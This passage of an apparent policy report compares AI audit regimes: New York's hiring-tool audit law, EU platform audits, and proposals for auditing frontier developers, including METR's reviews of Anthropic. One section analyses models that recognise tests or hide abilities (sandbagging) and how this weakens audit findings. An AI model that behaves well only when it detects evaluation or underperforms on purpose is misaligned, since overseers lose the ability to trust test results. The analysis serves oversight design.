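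An employer can have a sound financial reason to withhold a bad result. Suppose, with invented odds, that publishing a ratio of 0.67 creates a 5% chance of losing a $2 million discrimination case, an average cost of $100,000. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. If the chance of such a fine is 1%, withholding the result costs about $5,500 on average. Publishing would be cheaper only if the chance of the fine exceeded about 18%. An employer with a good result has no such reason to withhold it, so job seekers see the good results.

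In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied a larger collection of audits and found less favorable results. They gathered every report they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports containing 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier study less than it seems to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if just one is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

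The figures are often unreliable. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of selection rates that missing data could conceal. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*). In the example above, if the rate for white men stayed at 30%, the ratio for Black women could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.56 with 100 applicants of unknown background.

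Where this calculation was possible, 70% of the published ratios might really have been below 0.8. This worst case assumes that all the applicants whose background is unknown belong to one group. If they resemble the other applicants, the share falls to 28%.

Some audits provide almost no information about the tool in use. About 16% of the reports relied on test data instead of data from real applicants, which the rules allow when real data are too scarce. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Employers may also share an audit that pools data from several users of the same tool, so the report on an employer's website might include few or none of its own applicants. 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition. Auditors had evidently disagreed about which group to use for comparison, which should be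 the simplest step of the calculation.

Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law's duties fall on employers, but most employers lease their tools, and the vendor often holds the data. Auditors described vendors that refused to release data or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor said the city's vague guidance would make it easy to pick rows of data that gave excellent results.

### How the city enforced the law

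The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached it. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

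The department had also checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible breaches, on matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the department could not have found employers that broke the law by publishing none.

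In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and pointed to its limited resources. Because so few complaints could reach it, the lack of evidence does little to show that employers were complying. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and part of another. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether audits are annual, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to look into why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding breaches without them, or fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt were writing for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so stricter enforcement would bring the firm business.

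Accounts of the department's powers conflict. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that the department may enforce the law proactively but rarely does. Under either account, the department could read employers' websites without special powers.

The city's stated priorities have since changed. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner at the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. This is promising for Local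 Law 144, but the department must divide its attention between hiring tools, personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

### Europe's audits of very large platforms

The audit duty in Article 37 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designates them by user numbers, so a company cannot avoid the duty by describing its decision-making differently. It has to challenge its designation in court, as Zalando and Amazon did. The EU's General Court rejected both challenges in 2025.

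Each year, the platform hires an outside organisation to check whether it has met its obligations under the Act. These range from handling users' complaints to assessing and reducing "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to fundamental rights. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer its questions. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and it may not sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the year before or after. It can keep the same client for at most ten years. These rules limit conflicts of interest from consulting contracts, but the auditor still depends on the platform for next year's work.

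The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative. In the last two cases, the report must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to set out what it will do and justify any decision not to follow a recommendation. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, though it may remove confidential material.

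The first 19 services to be designated began publishing their audit reports in late 2024. Large professional firms did much of the work. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and the consultancy FTI audited X. Several reports recorded breaches of particular obligations. In New York, by contrast, an employer can avoid publishing a bad result by deciding that the law does not apply to it.

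The depth of these audits is harder to judge. Some obligations are easy to check, such as publishing a transparency report on time, but others are not. The Act requires measures against systemic risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" without setting a figure for how much harmful material a recommendation system may show to teenagers. One auditor might accept a documented process for reducing the risk, while another might test whether the process works. Both could give a positive opinion, so a reader would learn little about the two platforms by comparing them. The published versions of the audit reports also lack some of the evidence, and the Act does not provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests.

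Little evidence suggests that the audits prompted the Commission's early cases. By the time the first reports appeared, it had already opened proceedings against X, TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and Temu. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from proceedings that began two years earlier, before any platform had completed an audit. The Commission used its own powers to demand information and inspect companies. Audits may have contributed to later cases, and a platform that ignores a published recommendation will find it hard to claim it was unaware of the problem, but a negative opinion does not oblige the Commission to act.

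### AI systems inside the platforms

Since July 2026, risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act have also been the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines, according to the preamble of the European Union's amendments to the AI Act. The AI Office can still investigate and penalise breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

If LinkedIn, a designated platform, built a tool into its site that ranked job applicants for recruiters, it would assess the tool under the AI Act without an outside assessor. The platform's annual audit under the Digital Services Act would therefore be the only regular outside examination. That auditor checks whether the platform has identified and reduced systemic risks, including discrimination, but does not have to check the tool's training data, accuracy or human oversight against the AI Act's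 requirements.

The preamble also bars the authorities from using information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other unless the company agrees. If an auditor found evidence that the ranking tool broke the AI Act, and the platform removed that evidence from the published report as confidential, the AI Office might have to obtain it again through its own investigation. Legislators could fix this by letting the two enforcement teams share audit findings directly.

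### Design choices that explain the results

| Design choice | New York's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a company is covered | In practice, the employer | The Commission, using user numbers |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's own website | The report and the platform's response, without confidential material |
| Duty to repair | None | A plan within a month, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation |
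| Re-checks | No routine re-tests | No routine re-tests, but the Commission can inspect |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Complaints | To the city, if the call gets through | To a national regulator |

Letting employers decide whether the law covered them probably weakened enforcement in New York the most, because it undermined the other measures. Fines don't deter employers who can plausibly claim to be exempt, and a complaint line is of little use to applicants who don't know that software was involved. Wright and colleagues propose covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would cover some tools that hardly affect decisions, but the employers using them could at least be identified.

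The Commission can designate a few dozen giant platforms one at a time, but no city could do that for every employer. A legislator who wants to cover CV screeners could instead put the duty on the vendor and require it to list each audited version in a public register. An employer would then only have to check that its tool was listed. If the notice to candidates also named the tool, a rejected applicant could quickly look it up and would have something specific to complain about. New York City could not easily impose this duty on vendors, because many are outside its jurisdiction, but a national or European law could.

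A register would also preserve old results. Gerchick and colleagues often found that a new audit had replaced the previous one at the same web address, so readers could not see whether a tool had improved. They recommend a central collection with a standard format, version numbers and a ban on overwriting old audits.

A duty to repair must specify when it applies. Wright and colleagues favour a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. But a fixed minimum would encourage vendors to tune their tools to score just above it, and a fair tool would sometimes fail because of chance variation in a small group. It would be safer for a ratio below 0.8 to start a deadline. The vendor might have sixty days either to justify the gap with evidence about the job or to correct the tool and have it retested. A vendor that did neither would have to withdraw the tool.

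Larger fines would give employers more reason to publish audit reports, and so would protecting those that publish from lawsuits. That protection has a serious drawback, because it takes evidence away from people the tool harmed. A narrower version could give the employer a short period to repair the tool, while leaving applicants free to sue over past rejections. Neither change would help much unless the authority also looked for missing reports and re-tested some of the published results, as Gujarat's pollution regulator did with its back-checks.

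### Do audits improve with practice?

Defenders of Local Law 144 can reasonably reply that the first rounds of any audit regime are poor. One New York auditor compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it has begun to build expertise and has made some employers consider what their tools do. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

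The second round has shown little improvement so far. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024, though the law requires a yearly audit of any tool still in use. Some of the other 12 employers may have dropped their tools or moved their reports. Almost all of the 13 kept the same auditor and the same type of data, and some of the new reports seemed to draw on data from the same period as the old ones. The Comptroller's review, which ran until two years after enforcement began, still found basic failures in handling complaints. It is too early to know whether the department's 2026 reforms have changed this.

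The European audits have a better chance of improving, because each report includes a public list of recommendations for the next auditor to follow up. The first platforms have now completed three annual audit periods. If the same recommendation keeps appearing in a platform's reports, the audits are not working, however polished the reports have become. A drop in repeated recommendations would be good evidence that the audits work, provided the Commission's own inspections confirm the fixes.

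Time alone is unlikely to make audits reliable. Gujarat's pollution auditors were still inventing readings after thirteen years of compulsory audits, and they became more honest only when their incentives changed.

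## What audits can do for the safety of the most capable models

A product audit examines whether a product works properly in its intended use, usually before the vendor sells it. That suits a CV screener but misses many of the most serious risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If a vendor builds its screener on a frontier model, an auditor can measure how the screener treats applicants over fifty. But the same model may also be able to find security holes in a hospital's computers, and testing the screener on CVs would not reveal that.

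Some dangers arise where a product auditor has no reason to look. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers also use new models internally, to write code and run experiments, before offering them for sale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some companies, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not prioritize outside release. A law that requires an audit only before a sale may never apply to such a company.

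Some of these risks have already materialised. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and others, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

### A proposal to audit the whole company

In a paper published in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed having outside auditors use confidential information to verify a frontier developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The proposal applies to models no more than a year behind the best. It focuses on developers that keep their model weights private, so it offers much less for models that anyone can download and modify.

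The audits would cover four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the model; theft of models or data; and wider social effects, such as addiction to AI. Auditors would look at the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters because large training runs need many chips for a long time. If a developer cannot account for a tenth of its computing power, it may have trained a model that the auditor has never seen. Billing records could expose an unaudited version of a CV screener in a similar way.

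The main argument for examining the whole company is that an auditor can misjudge the overall danger even after assessing one part correctly. Brundage and colleagues call such mistakes "abstraction errors". A developer may have a well-controlled public chatbot and a riskier version for its own staff. It may connect the chatbot to a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single conversation may still help with a harmful task when other software splits the task into innocent-looking steps. A developer may also protect its public service well but leave the servers that hold the weights exposed.

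Their answer is to state how much each audit can establish. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
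| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
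| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Their dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume heavy investment soon, and they describe AAL-4 as infeasible today. They envision uses such as checking compliance with a safety agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's developers.

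The independence rules become stricter at higher levels. At every level, auditors' pay must not depend on the audit's result, and lead auditors should hold no shares in the company. From AAL-2, the proposal adds waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and asks audit firms to diversify their income. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay. Brundage and colleagues want progress on such payment models by the end of 2026. They also want a body like America's PCAOB to inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary.

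Many of the proposal's 48 listed authors work for organisations that could gain from it. They include staff of the frontier-model evaluators METR and Apollo Research, the insurer AI Underwriting Company, and the certification company UL Solutions. The proposal nonetheless acknowledges that the cheapest audits, at AAL-1, establish little, because auditors take the company's statements largely at face value.

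### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act covers frontier developers in a separate part, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Most of the large developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, although Meta declined to sign when the code was published in July 2025. Signatories agree to test each model with systemic risk themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too.

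The Code lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if a genuine early search finds no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Allowing this exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the duty when capabilities are growing fastest. Even when outside evaluation takes place, the developer chooses the evaluator. The Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and since August 2026 it can fine developers that break the underlying law.

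California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and disclose how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require an audit. Singer and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safeguards and publish evidence about them, and public bodies check the claims. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

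Illinois went further in 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the bill. The Act also has rules on access and on publishing the results. Developers must write a framework on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and internal governance, and update it every year. The framework presumably gives the auditor most of its criteria.

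Other states have started with the auditors. California's AB 1405 sets up a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The coalition reports that the state also enacted a version of SB 813 in 2026 that asks an agency to convene working groups on standards for verification organisations. Virginia told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. A register makes auditors easier to find and punish, but being listed is little evidence that an auditor can judge a frontier model unless entry depends on a demanding test.

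The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September 2026. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement of this kind. Its support does not show that the audits would be demanding, because a large developer can afford an audit more easily than a smaller rival can, and a single federal rule may suit it better than several state ones.

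The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more bluntly as "police yourselves". In December, the companies agreed on deadlines. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January.

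The auditors therefore arrive a month before the standards, which the companies write themselves, and have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if the accord required accreditation, but the criticism is fair. A signatory could keep its promise by hiring a team of specialists for a year or its own consultants for a week.

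| Rule | Who assesses | Against what | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators that the developer appoints, with exceptions | Systemic risks and the developer's own risk limits | Enough for a serious evaluation, including model internals where appropriate | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
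| California SB 53 | No compulsory outside assessor | The developer's own published framework | Whatever the developer grants | Up to $1 million per violation, for example for not following the framework |
| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory outside assessor | The developer's own published framework | Whatever the developer grants | Civil penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year | Presumably the developer's framework and the Act | The Act sets rules | Publication of the results |
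| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | An independent third party | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | None unless Congress passes it |
| White House accord | An auditor that the developer hires | Controls that the developer adopts | Left to the parties | Internal follow-up and board review, with no legal penalty |

Nearly all these rules measure a developer against a document it wrote itself. An auditor can check whether the company keeps its promises, which is useful, but a company that promises less will pass more easily. Legislators could limit this problem by setting a few requirements for all developers, such as a minimum level of protection for model weights, and leaving the rest to the developers' frameworks.

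### What outside reviewers have found

The most detailed public record of outside review concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and METR, a California non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft with METR. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

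Later reviews varied in depth and in how critical they were. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 mostly clear. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It would have been hard to make that criticism with confidence without access to the survey.

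The terms of these reviews matter as much as the findings. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one staff interview. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points in response to its comments. Even when an honest developer gives an evaluator this much freedom, outsiders may still be unable to tell what would have happened to a damning review.

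Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It also named SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Accenture has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. Under EU rules for auditors of very large platforms, such a relationship would at least need close examination.

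METR's fullest investigation concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models may improve them faster than it improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used computing that Anthropic provided free.

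The team studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training records and computing use. Most of its members concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

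The access was most clearly useful for comparing what Anthropic told the public with what it believed internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, describes the difference. In August, the public version of Anthropic's risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Both statements in the public version were accurate, but they were more reassuring than the private version would have been.

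In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This disagreement is useful because it showed readers which of the company's two claims looked less secure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.

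The redactions leave outsiders with the weaker part of the evidence. On Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A sceptic could read those figures as a slight acceleration. METR's confidence in a doubling came partly from material that nobody else can check, and it admitted that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

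Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy, since publishing the methods could make the race faster if AI research is already accelerating. That is a reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but not necessarily from a government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. Brundage and colleagues would give the complete version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and would send disputes over redactions to arbitration. Legislators could easily add both rules to an audit requirement.

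The investigation is hard to place among the assurance levels. It lasted almost three months and involved internal records and interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would. But METR did not try out the unreleased models, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR also answered only one question about one company. No outsider has published an equally deep examination of, for example, how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

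### Models that recognise a test

A capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. It might also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. These problems affect all testing of frontier models but seldom arise with a CV screener. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

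Audits can be much less likely to find dangerous behaviour if a model recognises when it is being tested. In a hypothetical example, a model does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it never recognises tests, an auditor who runs 300 of them has a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If it recognises 90% of tests, the failure rate in the audit drops to 0.1%, and the chance of seeing no failures rises to 74%.

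If the model recognises a share *q* of the tests, the upper limit that an auditor can set on the failure rate after *n* clean tests rises from the usual 3/*n* to about 3/(*n*(1 − *q*)). For 300 tests and a *q* of 0.9, the limit is 10% instead of 1%. Running ten times as many tests would bring it back to 1%, but the auditor would have to know *q* to work this out, and in practice it does not. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will help.

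Auditors can respond by making tests more like real work, or by studying records of what the model did for actual users and for the developer's own staff. They can also read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, which Anthropic let METR do with Mythos 5.1. With access to the model's internals, they can look for signs that it has recognised a test. None of these methods is dependable yet. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained did much worse on unfamiliar lies, even with full access to a model's internals.

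A model that recognises tests may behave well only during them, but much of a company-wide audit does not depend on the model's behaviour. An auditor can try to break into the servers that hold the weights, or check whether managers delayed a release when a test went badly. Test awareness is therefore a much stronger objection to certifying a model as harmless than to auditing the company's security and decisions. It also makes those parts of the audit more important, because safeguards around the model have to work even if its good behaviour in tests was misleading.

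### Slow methods and few reviewers

If models now improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, as METR estimates, a year between audits allows about two years of progress at the old pace. A finding about last autumn's model is therefore weak evidence about this autumn's. Technical standards take even longer, so a test for a dangerous ability may be obsolete by the time a standards body agrees on it.

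Testing is difficult even without this time pressure. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. There is also little agreement on which risks matter most or how they would arise. A notified body that examines a lift can rely on a long record of lift accidents, but nobody has such a record for AI-assisted biological attacks.

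Brundage and colleagues propose setting the frequency of each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A large training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automatic monitoring would track changes to the public service between reviews. Each conclusion would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer held. For example, if an auditor had approved a model on the condition that it could not run programs, the approval would end the day the developer gave it that ability.

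Automatic lapses work well for changes that somebody can observe, but less well when the model becomes better at something nobody thought to monitor. They would also be unpopular with customers, who might see an approval lapse several times a year, so developers would press auditors to define the conditions for a lapse loosely.

The shortage of reviewers differs here from the shortage for ordinary products, because far fewer people would probably be needed. METR's investigation took roughly 28 person-weeks. If the same effort could cover each of the four groups of risks at each of the six signatories of the White House accord, twice a year, the total would be 48 investigations and about 1,340 person-weeks, or the work of some 30 people. Even if the true figure were five times as high, it would be a small fraction of the 1,670 auditors estimated for 10,000 ordinary products.

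Auditors who are both expert and independent are hard to find. Someone who can judge whether a model could help to make a pathogen, or whether a training record is complete, can usually earn far more at a developer, and many of these experts own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees and shareholders contribute to specific technical tasks if they disclose their interests, but not lead an audit. They also suggest training academic researchers as part-time auditors. Liability may deter others, since a developer whose share price fell after a critical report could ruin a small audit firm with a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who follow good practice, provided that somebody remains liable for the harm.

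### When a clean report makes things worse

An audit that misses problems can do harm as well as waste money, because people act on it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer has a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit would find half of such flaws and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%, which is a real improvement. But if customers treat the report as proof of safety and use the model twice as widely, the expected harm is slightly higher than before the audit.

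Cheap audits carry the greatest risk of this kind. An AAL-1 report might say that in three weeks of testing, the auditor found no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A press officer could shorten that to "independently audited for cyber risk". Desai similarly says that buyers might mistake a narrow finding for a broad endorsement. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. This seems most likely if the law shields companies from lawsuits once they pass an audit. Brundage and colleagues, who otherwise strongly support auditing, say that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

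Defenders of audits reply that without them the public relies on developers' own statements, which can be just as falsely reassuring. METR's comparison of the public and private risk reports supports this argument. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States has also found safety problems before release, which developers then corrected. The benefit came from the corrections and did not depend on anyone trusting a certificate.

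A legislator can keep that benefit and reduce the danger by controlling what a company may say about its audit. The law could require every public reference to the audit to state the assurance level, the date, the exact systems examined and any requests that the company refused. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. A finding of "unable to assess" would then hurt the company, whereas a refusal now usually has no consequences for it because few readers learn of it.

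### Whether a market for ordinary product audits would help

Compulsory audits of products such as CV screeners would create a much larger profession than frontier developers could support alone. If six developers each paid $5 million a year for an AAL-3 audit, auditors would earn $30 million a year. Annual audits of 10,000 ordinary products at €10,000 each would bring in more than three times as much. Auditors trained and institutions built for the larger market might also serve the smaller one.

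Some product-auditing skills would carry over to frontier models. An auditor who has traced a change in recruitment software from request to release can do the same for a frontier model, and will recognise a risk file written just before the audit. Product auditors also learn how to handle trade secrets and write findings that hold up when disputed. Auditors need these skills to examine a company's governance, which is a large part of what Brundage and colleagues propose. Computer security specialists could move between the two markets most easily, because protecting data and protecting model weights require similar defences.

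Auditing ordinary high-risk products would not teach the rarest skills, such as drawing out a model's hidden abilities or recognising when it is behaving well only because it is being tested. Auditors used to checking CV screeners for age bias might even bring the wrong habits to a frontier developer, looking for a complete set of documents when the danger lies in a model that the documents leave out. The obvious remedy is a mixed team. A large audit firm could lead the work and hire evaluators such as METR or SecureBio for the technical parts, though the lead auditor would need enough expertise to notice when a subcontractor was wrong. The accounting profession has begun to combine auditing with technical testing. Desai reports that the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company now offer an examination of a firm's controls together with quarterly technical tests of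 its AI agents. Both organisations sell or promote these services, and testing AI agents in ordinary businesses is still quite different from auditing a frontier laboratory.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. The EU's rules for Annex III products do not apply until December 2027, and most of those products will not need an outside assessor even then. The White House accord calls for six companies to hire auditors by the end of 2026. Qualified auditors will have to come from existing evaluators, universities, security firms or the developers themselves. In the early years, a product mandate might worsen the shortage of auditors, because firms auditing products would bid for the same machine-learning specialists.

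The institutions that oversee audits of ordinary products are likely to transfer to frontier models better than the auditors' skills. One authority could inspect auditors in both markets, publish their conflicts of interest and remove them from a register, with separate qualifications for frontier work. A wider market could also make frontier auditors more independent. Financial auditors usually treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. If a firm's only clients were the six signatories, each paying the same fees, it would earn 17% of its income from each and could lose that share after a critical report. If it also audited hundreds of ordinary products, it could afford to lose a frontier client.

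Audits of the most capable models may also improve audits of ordinary products. If an independent auditor had already examined the language model underneath a CV screener, and the company that developed the model, the screener's auditor could rely on those findings and concentrate on recruitment. One good audit of a widely used model could therefore improve thousands of cheaper product audits. A mandate for ordinary products is no reason for legislators to delay audits of the most capable models. A separate duty could start sooner because it would cover so few companies and involve so little money by their standards.

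## Costs, trade and European competitiveness

The price of an audit would be negligible for a frontier developer but might matter to a start-up that sells CV-screening software. Supporters say that audits make European AI products easier to sell, and that auditing could become a European industry. Opponents say that audits burden European developers. The debate about Europe's economy often conflates these three claims. All three can be true at once, since the fee that burdens a developer is also an auditor's income. The EU's high-risk rules do not apply before December 2027, so the evidence on the burden consists of forecasts. The evidence on sales comes from other kinds of certification.

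### What the cost estimates cover

Most of the figures in this debate come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), produced by the Brussels research institute CEPS and two consultancies. The study estimated that bringing an average AI system, worth €170,000, into line with the planned requirements would cost €29,277, or 17% of the system's value. That includes about €11,000 for 343 hours of work at €32 an hour, plus €18,300 for data, security tests and extra staff.

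The European Commission settled on a much lower figure of €6,000 to €7,000 per application, according to a table published with its *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission left out accuracy and robustness, which it expected any competent developer to test anyway, and counted human oversight as a cost to the user. The remaining costs came to about €10,800, and the Commission assumed that developers would do roughly a third of this work without a law.

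| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Study, per system | €29,277 | All the requirements, as if the developer had done none of the work |
| Commission, per system | €6,000 to €7,000 | Data, documentation and information for users, less what developers do anyway |
| Notified body's review, per system | €3,000 to €7,500 | One to two and a half days of reading documents |
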